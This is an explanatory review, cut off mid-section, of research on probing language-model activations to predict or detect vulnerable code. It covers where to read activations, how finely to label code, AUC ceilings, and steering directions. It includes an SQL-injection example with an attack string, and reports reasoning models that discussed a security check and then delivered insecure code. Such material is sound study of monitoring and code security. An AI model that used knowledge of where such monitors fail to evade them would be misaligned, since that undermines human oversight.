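# Where to read activations and how finely to label code when probing for vulnerable code generation

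## What a probe reads and what a label marks

Language models write a growing share of new software, and some of their code does what the user asked but leaves an opening for an attacker. One way to study how this happens is probing. A researcher records the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a piece of code, then trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict from those numbers whether the code is secure. If the probe succeeds on code outside its training data, the model's internal state carries information about security, regardless of what the model would say if asked. Such a probe could flag insecure code as the model generates it. It could also provide evidence about whether a model that writes insecure code represents that it is doing so.

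Anyone who builds a probe must choose where in the text to read activations and how much code each label covers. These choices largely determine what a good score means, and studies disagree on the best reading position.

### Tokens and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or stretches of indentation. A code model writes one token at a time, as *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) describes. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the prompt and the tokens so far, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can yield a secure program on one run and an insecure one on the next.

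The model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that stands for the token, and every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes this running sum as the residual stream. Here, an activation is the running sum at one token and one layer. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. A function of 200 tokens therefore produces 6,400 activations, and a typical probe uses one of them or an average across tokens at one layer.

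The activation at a token feeds the prediction of the *next* token. At the top layer, the model turns the vector at token 50 into probabilities for token 51. A probe that reads just before a choice thus reads the state from which the model makes that choice.

### Training and scoring a probe

Most probes are logistic regressions. Write *h* for an activation. The probe has one weight for each number in *h*, collected in a vector *w*, and a single extra number *b*. It computes

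p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w · h multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ squeezes that sum into the range from 0 to 1, and the researcher treats p as the probability that the code is insecure. Training consists of finding good values for *w* and *b*. Each training example has a label y, 1 for insecure and 0 for secure, and a loss called cross-entropy:

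loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

The loss is near zero when p is close to the label and grows without limit as p approaches the opposite label. An optimiser adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the average loss. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the term "probe" for classifiers of this kind. They point out that the training problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. They also keep the model frozen while the probe trains. Such a probe measures only how well a flat boundary through the space of activations separates the two classes, not whether the model uses that separation.

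With 4,096 weights, a probe can fit a few hundred examples by chance, so researchers usually penalise large weights and always score the probe on examples held out of training. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) hold out 20% of their data. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) also keeps all code from one software project on the same side of the split, since near-copies on both sides would inflate the score.

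The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random insecure example above a random secure one. Suppose a probe gives three insecure functions the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two secure functions 0.5 and 0.2. The insecure function scores higher in five of the six possible insecure-secure pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half a win, so a probe that gives everything the same score gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

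An AUC pooled over many tasks compares functions that do different jobs, such as database access and file handling, so a probe can get a high AUC just by recognising which tasks tend to produce vulnerable code. Wiryadi therefore pairs each function from a set of real vulnerabilities with its own fix and counts how often the probe scores the vulnerable version higher. Both versions do the same job, so recognising the task does not help.

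### The causal mask

Attention is the only step in a transformer that moves information from one token's vector to another's. For each token i, it takes a weighted sum over tokens j, with weights that depend on how relevant each j is to i. In a model that writes from left to right, a mask sets the relevance score of every token after i to minus infinity, which gives those tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) used this mask in the original transformer's decoder so that the prediction for a position could depend only on earlier outputs.

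The restriction holds however many layers are stacked. In the first layer, the vector at token i depends only on tokens 1 to i. The second layer computes its vector at token i from the first-layer vectors at positions 1 to i, none of which depends on any token after i. The same reasoning applies to every later layer.

So if two texts agree up to token i, their activations at token i are identical in every layer, however the texts continue. Software that serves models to users depends on this. vLLM's documentation page *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how the program stores the internal states of one request and reuses them for any later request with the same opening, without changing the output. An activation can therefore contain the text of a flaw only if it is at the flaw or after it. Anything a probe finds earlier must come from the prompt and the harmless code written so far.

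Because of the mask, an activation depends on which tokens precede it, not on how they were produced. A researcher can therefore use teacher forcing, which means saving a model's output, feeding it back in as fixed text and recording the activations in a single pass. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) generates code with one software library, replays it with another and reports small differences in token probabilities between the two. The replayed activations thus match the originals only up to rounding, and only within one setup. Teacher forcing also lets a researcher feed in code that people wrote, but the activations then come from a model processing someone else's program and are weak evidence of what it would have written itself.

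### One function, written twice

Suppose that a user asks for a Python function that looks up a person by name in a database, and the model answers with this:

```python
import sqlite3

def find_user(db_path, username):
    """Look up one user by name.

    Returns a dictionary with the user's details,
    or None if the database holds no such user.
    """
    conn = sqlite3.connect(db_path)
    conn.row_factory = sqlite3.Row
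    try:
        cur = conn.cursor()
        cur.execute("SELECT id, name, email, role FROM users WHERE name = '" + username + "'")
        row = cur.fetchone()
        if row is None:
            return None
        return {
            "id": row["id"],
            "name": row["name"],
            "email": row["email"],
            "role": row["role"],
        }
    except sqlite3.Error as exc:
        raise RuntimeError("User lookup failed") from exc
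    finally:
        conn.close()
```

The function has about 200 tokens, depending on the model's tokenizer. It works for the name `alice`, but the `cur.execute` line inserts the name directly into an SQL database query, and a visitor can type `' OR '1'='1` as a name. The condition then becomes `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true for every row, so the function returns the first user's record. This flaw is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software flaw types.

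The secure version differs in one line:

```python
        cur.execute("SELECT id, name, email, role FROM users WHERE name = ?", (username,))
```

This is a parameterised query. The database receives the name separately from the command and treats it as a value, whatever it contains. The two functions form a matched pair, with secure and insecure code for the same task. Wiryadi gets such pairs by matching original code with its repair. Yan and Yao sample one prompt repeatedly until the model has produced both kinds, then train their probes on the resulting pairs.

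Five places in the function matter for what follows.

| Position | Where it falls in the insecure version | Can its activation differ from the secure version's? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt end | Last token of the request, before any output | No |
| Token before the decisive token | The `=` after `WHERE name` | No |
| Decisive token | `'"`, where the secure version has `?"` | Yes, because of this one token |
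| End of the vulnerable line | The bracket that closes `cur.execute(...)` | Yes, and the flaw is now complete |
| End of the snippet | The bracket that closes `conn.close()` | Yes, though the 13 lines before it match |

The first two rows assume that both versions came from the same prompt. Any probe that reads at the `=` must then give them the same score. It can still learn how likely the insecure continuation is at that point, by comparing this opening with the openings of other programs.

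The code becomes vulnerable only at `username`, two tokens after the decisive token `'"`. After `'"`, the model could still append a fixed name from the program itself, which no attacker controls. At the end of the snippet, the activations for the two versions can differ even though the last 13 lines are the same, because attention reaches back to the line where they differ.

Some studies read many positions and pool them. Wiryadi tries the last token, the mean, the maximum and a maximum over a sliding window. A mean over the whole function gives the half-dozen tokens of the unsafe expression about 3% of the weight, although later tokens may also carry information about it. A maximum can pick out a single strong response, even if that response is accidental.

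### Labels for a snippet, a line or a token

The label is a separate choice from the reading position. A snippet label is one mark for the whole function: insecure. Line labels mark the `cur.execute` line as insecure and the other 23 non-blank lines as secure. Token labels go inside the line. With 1 for insecure, part of the function comes out like this when each token takes the label of the unit it belongs to:

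| Label level | `import` | `name` | `=` | `'"` | `+` | `username` | `+` | `"'"` | `return` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Line | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

(`name` and `=` are the ones just before the decisive token, and `return` comes from a later line.)

A snippet label can come from a security test that runs the program or from a tool that scans the source. Finer labels usually come from comparing a faulty program with its repair. Klassert, who studies ordinary bugs rather than security flaws, has a second model repair each failing program, marks the tokens that the repair does not share with the original, and calls a line faulty if it contains a marked token. Labels made this way are debatable even for `find_user`. Both versions contain `username`, so a comparison may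 not mark it, although it carries the attacker's input. Missing checks are even harder to label because there is no token to mark, so the usual substitute is the line that the check should have protected.

Any reading position can go with any kind of label. Sternfeld and colleagues read activations at the end of the prompt and use one label for the program that the model then writes. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) also uses one label per program, but its probes read activations at the last token of the finished code. Klassert trains some probes on single positions with a label for the whole response, and others on every code token with the finer labels.

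### Anticipating, noticing and encoding

The claim that a model represents its own insecure code can mean several things. A model *anticipates* a flaw if activations before the flaw predict it better than the task and the prompt's wording do. It *notices* a flaw if activations, once the flaw has been written, identify it as a flaw better than the surface tokens alone do. It merely *encodes* the code if activations differ between the secure and insecure versions only because the text differs. These terms describe patterns in activations and don't imply awareness.

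A model has to distinguish `'"` from `?"` to write either query correctly, so we should expect some difference in its activations after the decisive token. That difference shows that the model encodes the distinction, but showing that it notices the vulnerability takes more evidence. If the `cur.execute` line appended a constant from the program instead of `username`, it would have the same quotation marks and plus signs but be harmless. A probe that still flagged the line would be responding to the appearance of string concatenation.

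A natural working assumption is that a probe at the end of the prompt shows whether the model anticipates a vulnerability, a probe at the vulnerable line shows whether it notices one, and a probe at the end of the snippet shows whether it encodes one. Each part of this assumption can fail. A probe at the end of the prompt may have learned only that requests about databases lead to vulnerable code more often than requests about sorting, which a classifier could learn from the prompt's words alone. A probe at the vulnerable line may detect only plus signs. Activations at the end of the snippet could hold more than a trace of the text if the model registered the flaw when it appeared and carried that information forward.

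The causal mask keeps activations from depending on later tokens, so a probe that succeeds before the decisive token reflects either anticipation of the flaw or the riskiness of the task and its wording. From the decisive token onwards, the probe may instead be detecting the flaw in the text, but the other two explanations remain possible because earlier computations can persist in later activations.

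## The case for reading before any code is written

The last token of the prompt is the cleanest place to look for anticipation of vulnerable code, because the model has processed the request but hasn't written any code yet. A probe that reads later, even before the decisive token, can pick up hints from the code so far. For example, if the model has already built two queries by concatenation, a human reader could guess that it will build the next one the same way.

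Reading activations before any code is written also leaves the most time to act. A system warned at this point can add a security instruction to the prompt or send the request to a stronger model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) routes math problems among models in this way. Its probes read each model's activations at the end of the prompt and estimate the chance that the model will solve the problem. A router then weighs that chance against the cost of running the model. On MATH, a standard set of problems, the router matched the strongest model's accuracy at about 70% lower cost. A router for coding requests could work the same way if prompt-end activations predicted security well enough.

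### Thousands of nearly identical prompts

Sternfeld and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on security. They use CWEval, a benchmark in which each coding task has one test for whether the program works and another for whether it contains a particular flaw. The tasks are in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. They study CodeLlama (70 billion parameters), DeepSeek-Coder (33 billion) and Qwen3-Coder (30 billion).

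For every token of a prompt, the researchers make 18 altered prompts. Six change a single character, six change three characters, and six replace the whole token with a similar one. The prompts average between 100 and 146 tokens, depending on the model and the language, so a typical task yields about 1,800 to 2,600 variants. The model answers each variant at temperature 0, which means it always takes the most probable next token.

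Tiny edits to a prompt can change whether the generated code is secure. Asked for a function that unpacks an archive into a folder, DeepSeek-Coder writes code that checks that every file will land inside that folder. When "otherwise," in the prompt's description is changed to "otherwiseV", the model leaves out the check, so unpacking a malicious archive can write files elsewhere on the machine.

The researchers then train one probe for each combination of model, language and CWE. Each probe reads a single layer at the last token of the prompt and predicts whether the program will be both functional and secure. A parallel set of probes predicts only whether the program will work. All of a model's probes use the same layer and probe type, which is logistic regression for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder and a small neural network for Qwen3-Coder. The choice of layer made little difference. Scores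 rose through roughly the first third of the network and then levelled off.

A combination gets a probe only if at least 10% of the mutations flip its label, since with fewer flips the rarer class is too small to train on. The scores therefore cover only tasks where the outcome depends on small edits, and exclude those that a model gets right or wrong almost regardless of the wording.

The mean AUC on held-out prompts was about 0.70 for each model, but it varied with the type of flaw. Sternfeld and colleagues sort the flaws into two groups of nine. In input-handling flaws, such as SQL injection, untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation unchecked. In secure-defaults flaws, the program uses a weak setting, such as a short key or an outdated algorithm.

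| Flaw | Group | AUC, functional and secure | AUC, functional only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | Input handling | 0.830 | 0.713 |
| SQL injection | Input handling | 0.780 | 0.758 |
| XPath injection | Input handling | 0.640 | 0.665 |
| Broken cryptography (AES) | Secure defaults | 0.761 | 0.759 |
| Unsafe temporary file | Secure defaults | 0.690 | 0.632 |
| Weak cryptography (DSA) | Secure defaults | 0.584 | 0.611 |
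| Mean of the group | Input handling | 0.753 | 0.731 |
| Mean of the group | Secure defaults | 0.674 | 0.675 |

For the joint label, a one-sided rank test gives p = 0.009 for the gap between the groups. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the model determines the code's structure early. Fixing an input-handling flaw usually adds a statement or a guard, which changes the shape of the function, so the model must determine that shape before it starts writing. Fixing a weak default usually changes only one word or number inside a call, which the model can select when it reaches that point.

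Two outliers seem to support them. The fix for the AES flaw rewrites several statements, and that flaw scores highest in its group. The fix for XPath injection, an attack on queries over XML documents, keeps the call and changes only the query string and its arguments. That flaw scores lowest in its group. Moving each to the other group would widen the gap from 0.08 to 0.11, but the idea of moving them comes from the scores, so this is not an independent test. The researchers also drew the original groups by hand and acknowledge that the finding needs independent verification. If they settled the grouping after seeing the AUCs, the p-value is too low.

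### Unreadable is not the same as undecided

Sternfeld and colleagues describe the local choices as deferred to next-token sampling, but at temperature 0 the same prompt leads to the same program, apart from rounding differences on the hardware. When the researchers generated three answers to each original prompt, the test results differed in only 2 of 324 cases. The prompt therefore determines both the key length and the presence of a guard, and a perfect predictor with access to the model's full state could predict both. An AUC of 0.674 shows that this kind of probe has trouble predicting the outcome from one vector.

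A probe that reads only the last prompt token could fail for at least two reasons. The relevant information could be in the activations at earlier prompt tokens, which the model can still attend to when it reaches the call. Or the model may not have done the relevant computation yet. It runs through all its layers again for every token it writes, and the values that determine the key length may first appear dozens of tokens into the function, even if the prompt already determines the result.

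The second possibility is a reasonable version of Sternfeld and colleagues' explanation, with "left to sampling" changed to "not yet computed". Probe scores from the end of the prompt cannot distinguish it from the first possibility. Sternfeld and colleagues propose testing this by probing during generation.

### Insecure code or broken code

A program fails the joint label if it is insecure or doesn't work. The mix of these failures varies a great deal. On the original C prompts, CodeLlama wrote working programs for 15% of tasks and working, secure programs for 10%, so 85 of every 90 failures were programs that didn't work. For Qwen3-Coder on Python, the rates were 88% and 56%, and about three quarters of the failures were working programs with a security flaw.

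A probe for the joint label could therefore score well by recognising prompts that will produce broken code. The functional-only scores suggest that this explains much of the result. Across the fifteen flaws that appear under both labels, the joint AUC is higher by only 0.02 on average, and command injection alone accounts for more than 40% of that difference. The gap between input-handling and secure-defaults flaws also appears, though smaller, when the probe predicts functionality alone (0.731 against 0.675, p = 0.031). This does not refute the paper's explanation, because early structural choices could affect functionality too. But the probes may be detecting a general sign that something is wrong, perhaps that a mutation has garbled something important.

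A cleaner experiment would drop the programs that don't work and train the probe to separate secure from insecure code among the rest. The 10% rule would then exclude more tasks, because fewer mutations change security without breaking functionality.

The split between training and test data raises another doubt. Sternfeld and colleagues stratify their 20% hold-out so that both parts have the same proportion of each label, but they do not mention keeping all mutations of a token in the same part. Under an ordinary random split, if a test prompt had its 26th token altered, about 14 of the other 17 mutations of that token would be in the training data. At a few positions in their prompts, nearly all 18 mutations flip the outcome, so a probe needs only to recognise which token was altered. At most sensitive positions, only a few of the 18 mutations flip the outcome, so this shortcut would not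 give a perfect score, but it could still separate sensitive positions from harmless ones.

Holding out all mutations of a token together would remove the shortcut, as would a comparison with a classifier that sees only the altered text. Sternfeld and colleagues report neither. One strength of their design is that each probe compares variants of a single request, which holds the task fixed. But the claim of anticipation also requires activations to predict the flaw better than the prompt's wording does, and the wording is what differs between the variants.

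### A ceiling under sampling

At any temperature above 0, a model can generate both secure and insecure programs from the same prompt, and the activation at the end of the prompt is the same for all of them. A probe that reads this activation therefore cannot predict whether a particular program is insecure any better than r(x), the share of programs generated from prompt x that are insecure. The best possible probe ranks prompts by r(x).

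Suppose that a dataset contains two equally common prompts, A with a rate of 0.2 and B with a rate of 0.8. Of all insecure programs, 80% come from B. Of all secure programs, 20% come from B. Now draw one insecure and one secure program at random:

- With probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the insecure program comes from B and the secure one from A. The probe ranks them correctly.
- With probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, it is the other way round and the probe ranks them wrongly.
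- With probability 0.32, both come from the same prompt. The probe gives them equal scores, which counts as half a win.

The best AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. A better probe, a deeper layer or a larger dataset can't raise it. If the rates were 0.4 and 0.6, the same calculation would give 0.60.

For any collection of prompts, the ceiling is

best AUC = 1/2 + E|r − r′| / (4 r̄(1 − r̄)).

Here r and r′ are the rates of two prompts drawn independently at random, E|r − r′| is the average distance between them, and r̄ is the mean rate. In the example, the two draws pick different prompts half the time, so the average distance is 0.3. With r̄ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.3/1 = 0.80, as before. At temperature 0 every rate is 0 or 1, so the ceiling is 1.0 as long as both outcomes occur. Sternfeld and colleagues took their probe scores from runs at temperature 0, which is another reason not to blame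 sampling for the 0.70 they found. They also repeated the mutation experiment at temperature 0.8, with ten answers per prompt, and similar numbers of flaws proved sensitive to mutations.

A researcher can estimate the ceiling by sampling each prompt many times. With few samples per prompt, the estimate will be too high, because chance alone spreads the estimated rates apart. For example, if a hundred prompts all have a true rate of 0.5, five samples from each would produce estimated rates from 0 to 1 and suggest a ceiling well above the true ceiling of 0.5.

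A probe that reads only the end of the prompt can't exceed an AUC of 0.5 when comparing two programs sampled from the same prompt, because it scores every such pair as a tie. Reading slightly later can do better. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares answers to the same question using the hidden states at the first 48 tokens of each answer, by which point the model had almost never committed to a result. The probe reached an AUC of 0.74 on 73 held-out pairs, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 0.83. So some of what decides an outcome may become readable only after the model starts writing but before it makes the mistake, and a probe restricted to the end of the prompt would miss it.

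Rahman and colleagues drew three samples at each temperature for each task and model. For 86% of the insecure programs that worked, all the other samples from the same model, task and temperature were also insecure. If each program had two such samples to compare with, a constant insecurity rate of about 0.93 would produce that figure. Many prompts therefore seem to yield insecure code almost every time. This leaves plenty of room for a prompt-end probe to score well across tasks, and it would mostly need to recognise the task to do so.

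### What the task already predicts

Across 899 tasks and 12 models, Rahman and colleagues found that the choice of task explains 57% of the variance in whether a working program is insecure, while the choice of model explains 6%. The CWE that a task tests alone predicts insecurity with an AUC of 0.77.

That figure is a sensible minimum for any prompt-end probe trained across many tasks, because a probe that only matches it may only be detecting the type of task. That would show that the model represents what kind of program it is about to write, but not that it represents the program as insecure.

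Some of the task effect comes from the benchmarks rather than the model. In the benchmarks that Rahman and colleagues use, 98% of the tasks for CWE-770, which covers programs that consume resources without a limit, test for a limit that the prompt never states. The model cannot infer this limit, but a probe that detects this kind of task is still scored as correctly predicting the failure.

The 0.77 is not comparable with the 0.70 reported by Sternfeld and colleagues. Their probes compare variants of a single task, so the CWE is constant and a classifier that uses only the CWE would score 0.5. An AUC of 0.70 within a task may well be stronger evidence than 0.80 across tasks, if it holds under the wording controls.

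A fair test across tasks uses the same examples for the probe and the baselines. The researcher would train one baseline classifier on the CWE, another on the words of the prompt, and the probe on activations, then score all three on tasks left out of training, so that none can score well by memorising each task's rate of vulnerable code. Only the probe's extra AUC over the better baseline could reflect anticipation.

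### Other properties of the response

Work on properties other than security shows how much activations at the end of the prompt can predict, and how much of that a good baseline can also predict. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) proposes that if a model plans its response, a probe should be able to predict overall attributes of the response, such as its length, from the activations at the prompt.

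Some choices do seem readable this early. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studies a model's choice of whether to call an external tool. Linear probes predict the choice from activations before generation, in some cases before the first reasoning token. Pushing activations along the direction that separates the two choices flipped the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. This is stronger evidence than a probe score because it shows that the direction affects what the model does.

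The closest parallel to predicting whether code will be secure is predicting whether it will work. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, ran Qwen3-4B once on each of 444 programming problems and trained a probe on the activation at the last token of each prompt. The probe predicted whether the program would pass its tests with an AUC of 0.881. Because long prompts tend to describe hard problems, Di Cicco then subtracted the part of each activation value that prompt length linearly predicted. The AUC fell only to 0.842, while prompt length alone gave 0.657.

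But length is a weak stand-in for difficulty. The problems range from easy to hard, and Di Cicco does not control for difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues use the same benchmark, LiveCodeBench, and add a classifier based on the words in the prompt, weighted by how unusual they are. Its best AUC on code was 0.86, against 0.91 for the best activation probe. The results are not directly comparable with Di Cicco's, because the models differ and success means at least one working program in five attempts. Still, a large part of Di Cicco's 0.881 could come from the problem statement. On mathematics the activations added much more. For one small model using greedy decoding, the probe scored 0.84 and the word-based classifier 0.64.

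*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a worse result for probes on logical deduction problems. Its baseline uses four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises, the depth of the deduction and the length of the prompt. In tests of transfer to new conditions, this baseline beat every probe that read activations just before the answer.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason for the mixed results. It compares hidden-state probes with classifiers that use only the prompt. Hidden states add at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy in predicting whether an answer is correct, which is within the noise. They add 7.4 points over a word-based classifier in predicting whether the model refuses to answer or makes something up. The activations must contain the computation behind a refusal somewhere,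 because the model itself produces the refusal, but they need not represent correctness, which also depends on the outside world.

The model chooses whether `find_user` uses a parameterised query, but whether the result counts as vulnerable also depends on where `username` comes from and what the security test checks. A probe trained to predict the coding choice might therefore work at the end of the prompt even where a probe for the security label does poorly.

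Distance is another obstacle. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that in ordinary text, linear probes for a specific upcoming token steadily lose accuracy as the token gets further away. At eight tokens ahead, they do no better than a baseline that uses only token frequency. The paper looks for planning instead in tasks like rhyming verse, where the end of a line constrains what comes before it. If code resembles ordinary text in this respect, a probe at the end of the prompt will rarely predict a specific key length a hundred tokens ahead, although it might still predict that the function will contain a guard.

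### Changing the activation at the end of the prompt

A probe can succeed by reading information that the model never uses. An experiment on SQL injection checked for this in Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers, by changing the activation at the final prompt token. It used 22 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt that leads to safe queries and one that leads to unsafe queries. One safe prompt lists several parameterised queries and breaks off at `WHERE email =`. One unsafe prompt contains a function with "insecure" in its name, followed by a request for a similar one.

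The experimenter applied activation patching to eight pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. For each pair, they ran the safe prompt and saved its activation at the last token, then ran the unsafe prompt with the saved activation in place of its own at the last token, one layer at a time. They measured how far this shifted probability from tokens typical of string-building, such as `+` and `{`, towards tokens typical of parameterised queries, such as `?`. Patching in the last few layers had the largest effect.

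We can learn little from this pattern, because it would appear whatever the model represented. Patching the top layer at the final token replaces the unsafe prompt's next-token prediction with the safe prompt's, so the effect has to be large. An effect in the early or middle layers would be more interesting.

Reading before the model writes any code can also mean reading immediately before the token that decides whether the code is vulnerable. If a prompt breaks off at `WHERE email =`, for example, the model's next token is either `?` or a quotation mark. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tested a probe for the final answer in written-out reasoning. The probe was at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion and reached 0.857 one token before, so a reading right before a token may reflect only that the model is about to write it.

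The second half of the experiment is more informative. The experimenter averaged the difference between safe and unsafe activations at the last token and used the resulting direction to steer the model on 18 new prompts in five programming languages. Steering at layer 23, the last layer, raised the share of safe completions from 0.33 to 0.83, as judged by another language model. The direction therefore influences the code Phi-1.5 writes, even on prompts that weren't used to compute it. But it may represent placeholders rather than security, since at double strength one completion degenerated into a long run of conditions ending in `?`.

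The same technique could test anticipation if the prompt stopped well before the query, for instance after the docstring of `find_user`. The experimenter would patch a middle layer there and check whether the `cur.execute` line changes dozens of tokens later. A null result would be hard to interpret, since the model can still attend to every other token of the original prompt.

### Models that draft code while reasoning

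"Before any code" is ambiguous for a reasoning model, because the long chain of thought it writes before its answer can itself contain code. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined six such models on 173 coding tasks and compared the blocks of code in each model's reasoning with the code it finally delivered. On average, between 52.4% and 99.8% of the delivered lines appeared word for word in the reasoning, depending on the model and benchmark. The draft closest to the final code was complete after 45.2% to 89.1% of the reasoning, with an average of 203 to 6,028 tokens left before delivery.

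A probe at the last token before the final answer therefore reads an activation that may already contain the flaw. For Qwen3.6-35B, 98.6% of the delivered lines on CWEval were already in the drafts, so anything such a probe finds could have come from the model's own draft. *Why2Speak* (2026) makes the same point about explanations. Activations at the end of the reasoning may contain information copied from text the model has just produced, so they can't show what the model represented before writing it.

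Reading at the end of the user's request avoids this problem, but much can change before the model writes the code. Lugoloobi and colleagues measured the effect for GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics. As they raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUC of the linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The AUC of a small neural network fell only from 0.79 to 0.76, so much of the signal may remain in a form that a linear probe cannot read. *Why2Speak*, which studies models that choose between acting and abstaining, took readings at several points in the reasoning and found that the decision becomes readable late. The tool-calling results of Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest the opposite, so the timing probably depends on the decision.

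An intermediate position is the last token before the first draft begins. No code exists yet, but the model has often discussed the problem, and that discussion can be misleading. In one example from Han and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. Its reasoning named `#` and `?` as characters that make a prefix invalid. It then drafted a check for slashes and empty strings only, reviewed the draft, found it sufficient and delivered it unchanged. An attacker could use `#` to redirect the request to another site. A probe just before that draft would be reading activations that follow secure-sounding text, and to show anticipation it would have to outperform a classifier that reads the same text. Keyword matching would be a weak baseline, because between 5.4% and 61.1% of runs whose reasoning mentioned security or vulnerabilities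 still delivered insecure code.

Early drafts also weaken the practical argument for reading activations at the end of the prompt. Han and colleagues built a system that checks each statement of a draft against security rules. When a rule matches, the system interrupts the model, inserts a warning and lets the reasoning continue. They tested it with two models on tasks where the unassisted models had introduced vulnerabilities. The share of runs that produced secure, working code rose from below 15% to between 72.8% and 98.1%. The system doesn't have to predict flaws before the model writes code, because it detects them in the draft while the model can still fix them.

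## The case for reading at the vulnerable line

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* that vulnerabilities are often very localised. One wrong function name or key length can compromise a whole program. Their example is the pair of C functions `gets` and `fgets`. `gets` copies a line of input into memory without checking that it fits, so a long enough line overwrites whatever is stored next to it. Its replacement, `fgets`, takes a maximum length. If a model's activations encode such a flaw, the signal should be strongest at the flaw, and averaging over a 200-token function would dilute it.

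Two studies of finished code are consistent with this. Wiryadi compared ways of pooling tokens, and taking the maximum gave the best cross-validated AUC for four of the five models. A maximum over 16-token windows was best for the fifth. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) trained a probe that learns how much weight to give each token of a C or C++ function. Replacing the learned weights with a plain average lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, which is a large drop for a detector that gets about 60% of test functions right when guessing would get 50%. But both studies used human-written code, and neither result shows that the influential tokens were on the vulnerable line.

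Reading at the line also allows a close comparison, because the two versions of `find_user` are identical up to the `=` after `WHERE name`. A probe just before a call could test whether the model works out details such as a key length only at that point. If it does, that could explain why the prompt-end probes of Sternfeld and colleagues did worse on weak defaults. These arguments don't apply to flaws that consist of missing code, because such flaws have no token of their own.

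### Before, at and after the decisive token

"At the line" covers several positions a few tokens apart, and they answer different questions.

A probe at the `=`, just before the two versions diverge, can show whether the model is about to make the insecure choice. It can't show on its own that the model represents the choice as insecure. The top layer shows why. Let h be the top-layer activation at the `=`, and u(t) the vector that the model uses to score a candidate token t. Apart from a rescaling of h,

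log p(`'"`) − log p(`?"`) = [u(`'"`) − u(`?"`)] · h.

The right-hand side is a linear probe whose weights are the difference between two of the model's output vectors. Logistic regression on the top layer can therefore predict the insecure token just by learning those weights. If the model samples at temperature 1, p(`'"`) is the best prediction any probe at the `=` could make of whether that token comes next.

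One token later, `'"` is part of the input, so a probe with a perfect score here may have learned only to detect punctuation. `find_user` also isn't vulnerable yet at this point. Reading at the decisive token makes more sense for `gets`, since the call is unsafe whatever follows. MD5, an outdated hash function, is bad for storing passwords but harmless for detecting accidental changes to a file. A probe that flags `md5` in a password function but not in a file checker can't be relying on the token alone.

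By the closing bracket of `cur.execute(...)`, the model has processed the whole expression, including `username`, so this is the most natural place to look for a representation of the vulnerability. Tokenizers often merge a bracket with the punctuation around it, so the last token of the line may differ between the vulnerable and safe versions. The next line starts with `row` in both, so reading there compares activations at identical tokens. A difference at `row` could still reflect only the difference in the earlier text, so the probe should also not fire when the line appends a constant instead of `username`.

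A researcher with labelled code knows which line to read, but a monitor that runs while a model writes code has to score every line. If the monitor had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each secure line, it would raise at least one false alarm on the 23 secure lines of `find_user` 69% of the time.

### A security direction from a forced choice

Wendlinger and colleagues made the most direct attempt to test whether models notice flaws in their own code. They concluded that models are often aware of vulnerabilities as they generate insecure code. They studied six open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and most of their analysis concerns Llama-3.1-8B.

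Their method starts away from code generation. From a public synthetic dataset, they take more than 400 pairs of vulnerable and corrected snippets for each of Python, C/C++ and Java. Each prompt shows both snippets of a pair, marked (A) and (B), and asks the model which one it chooses. The researchers then append "(A)" to one copy of the prompt and "(B)" to another, and record the activations at the answer. The security direction v is the difference in means:

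v = average over all pairs of [activation at the secure answer − activation at the insecure answer].

The two copies differ only in the answer, so the researchers don't have to search for the right token inside the code. They also randomise which letter stands for the secure snippet, so the difference between the letters themselves roughly cancels out.

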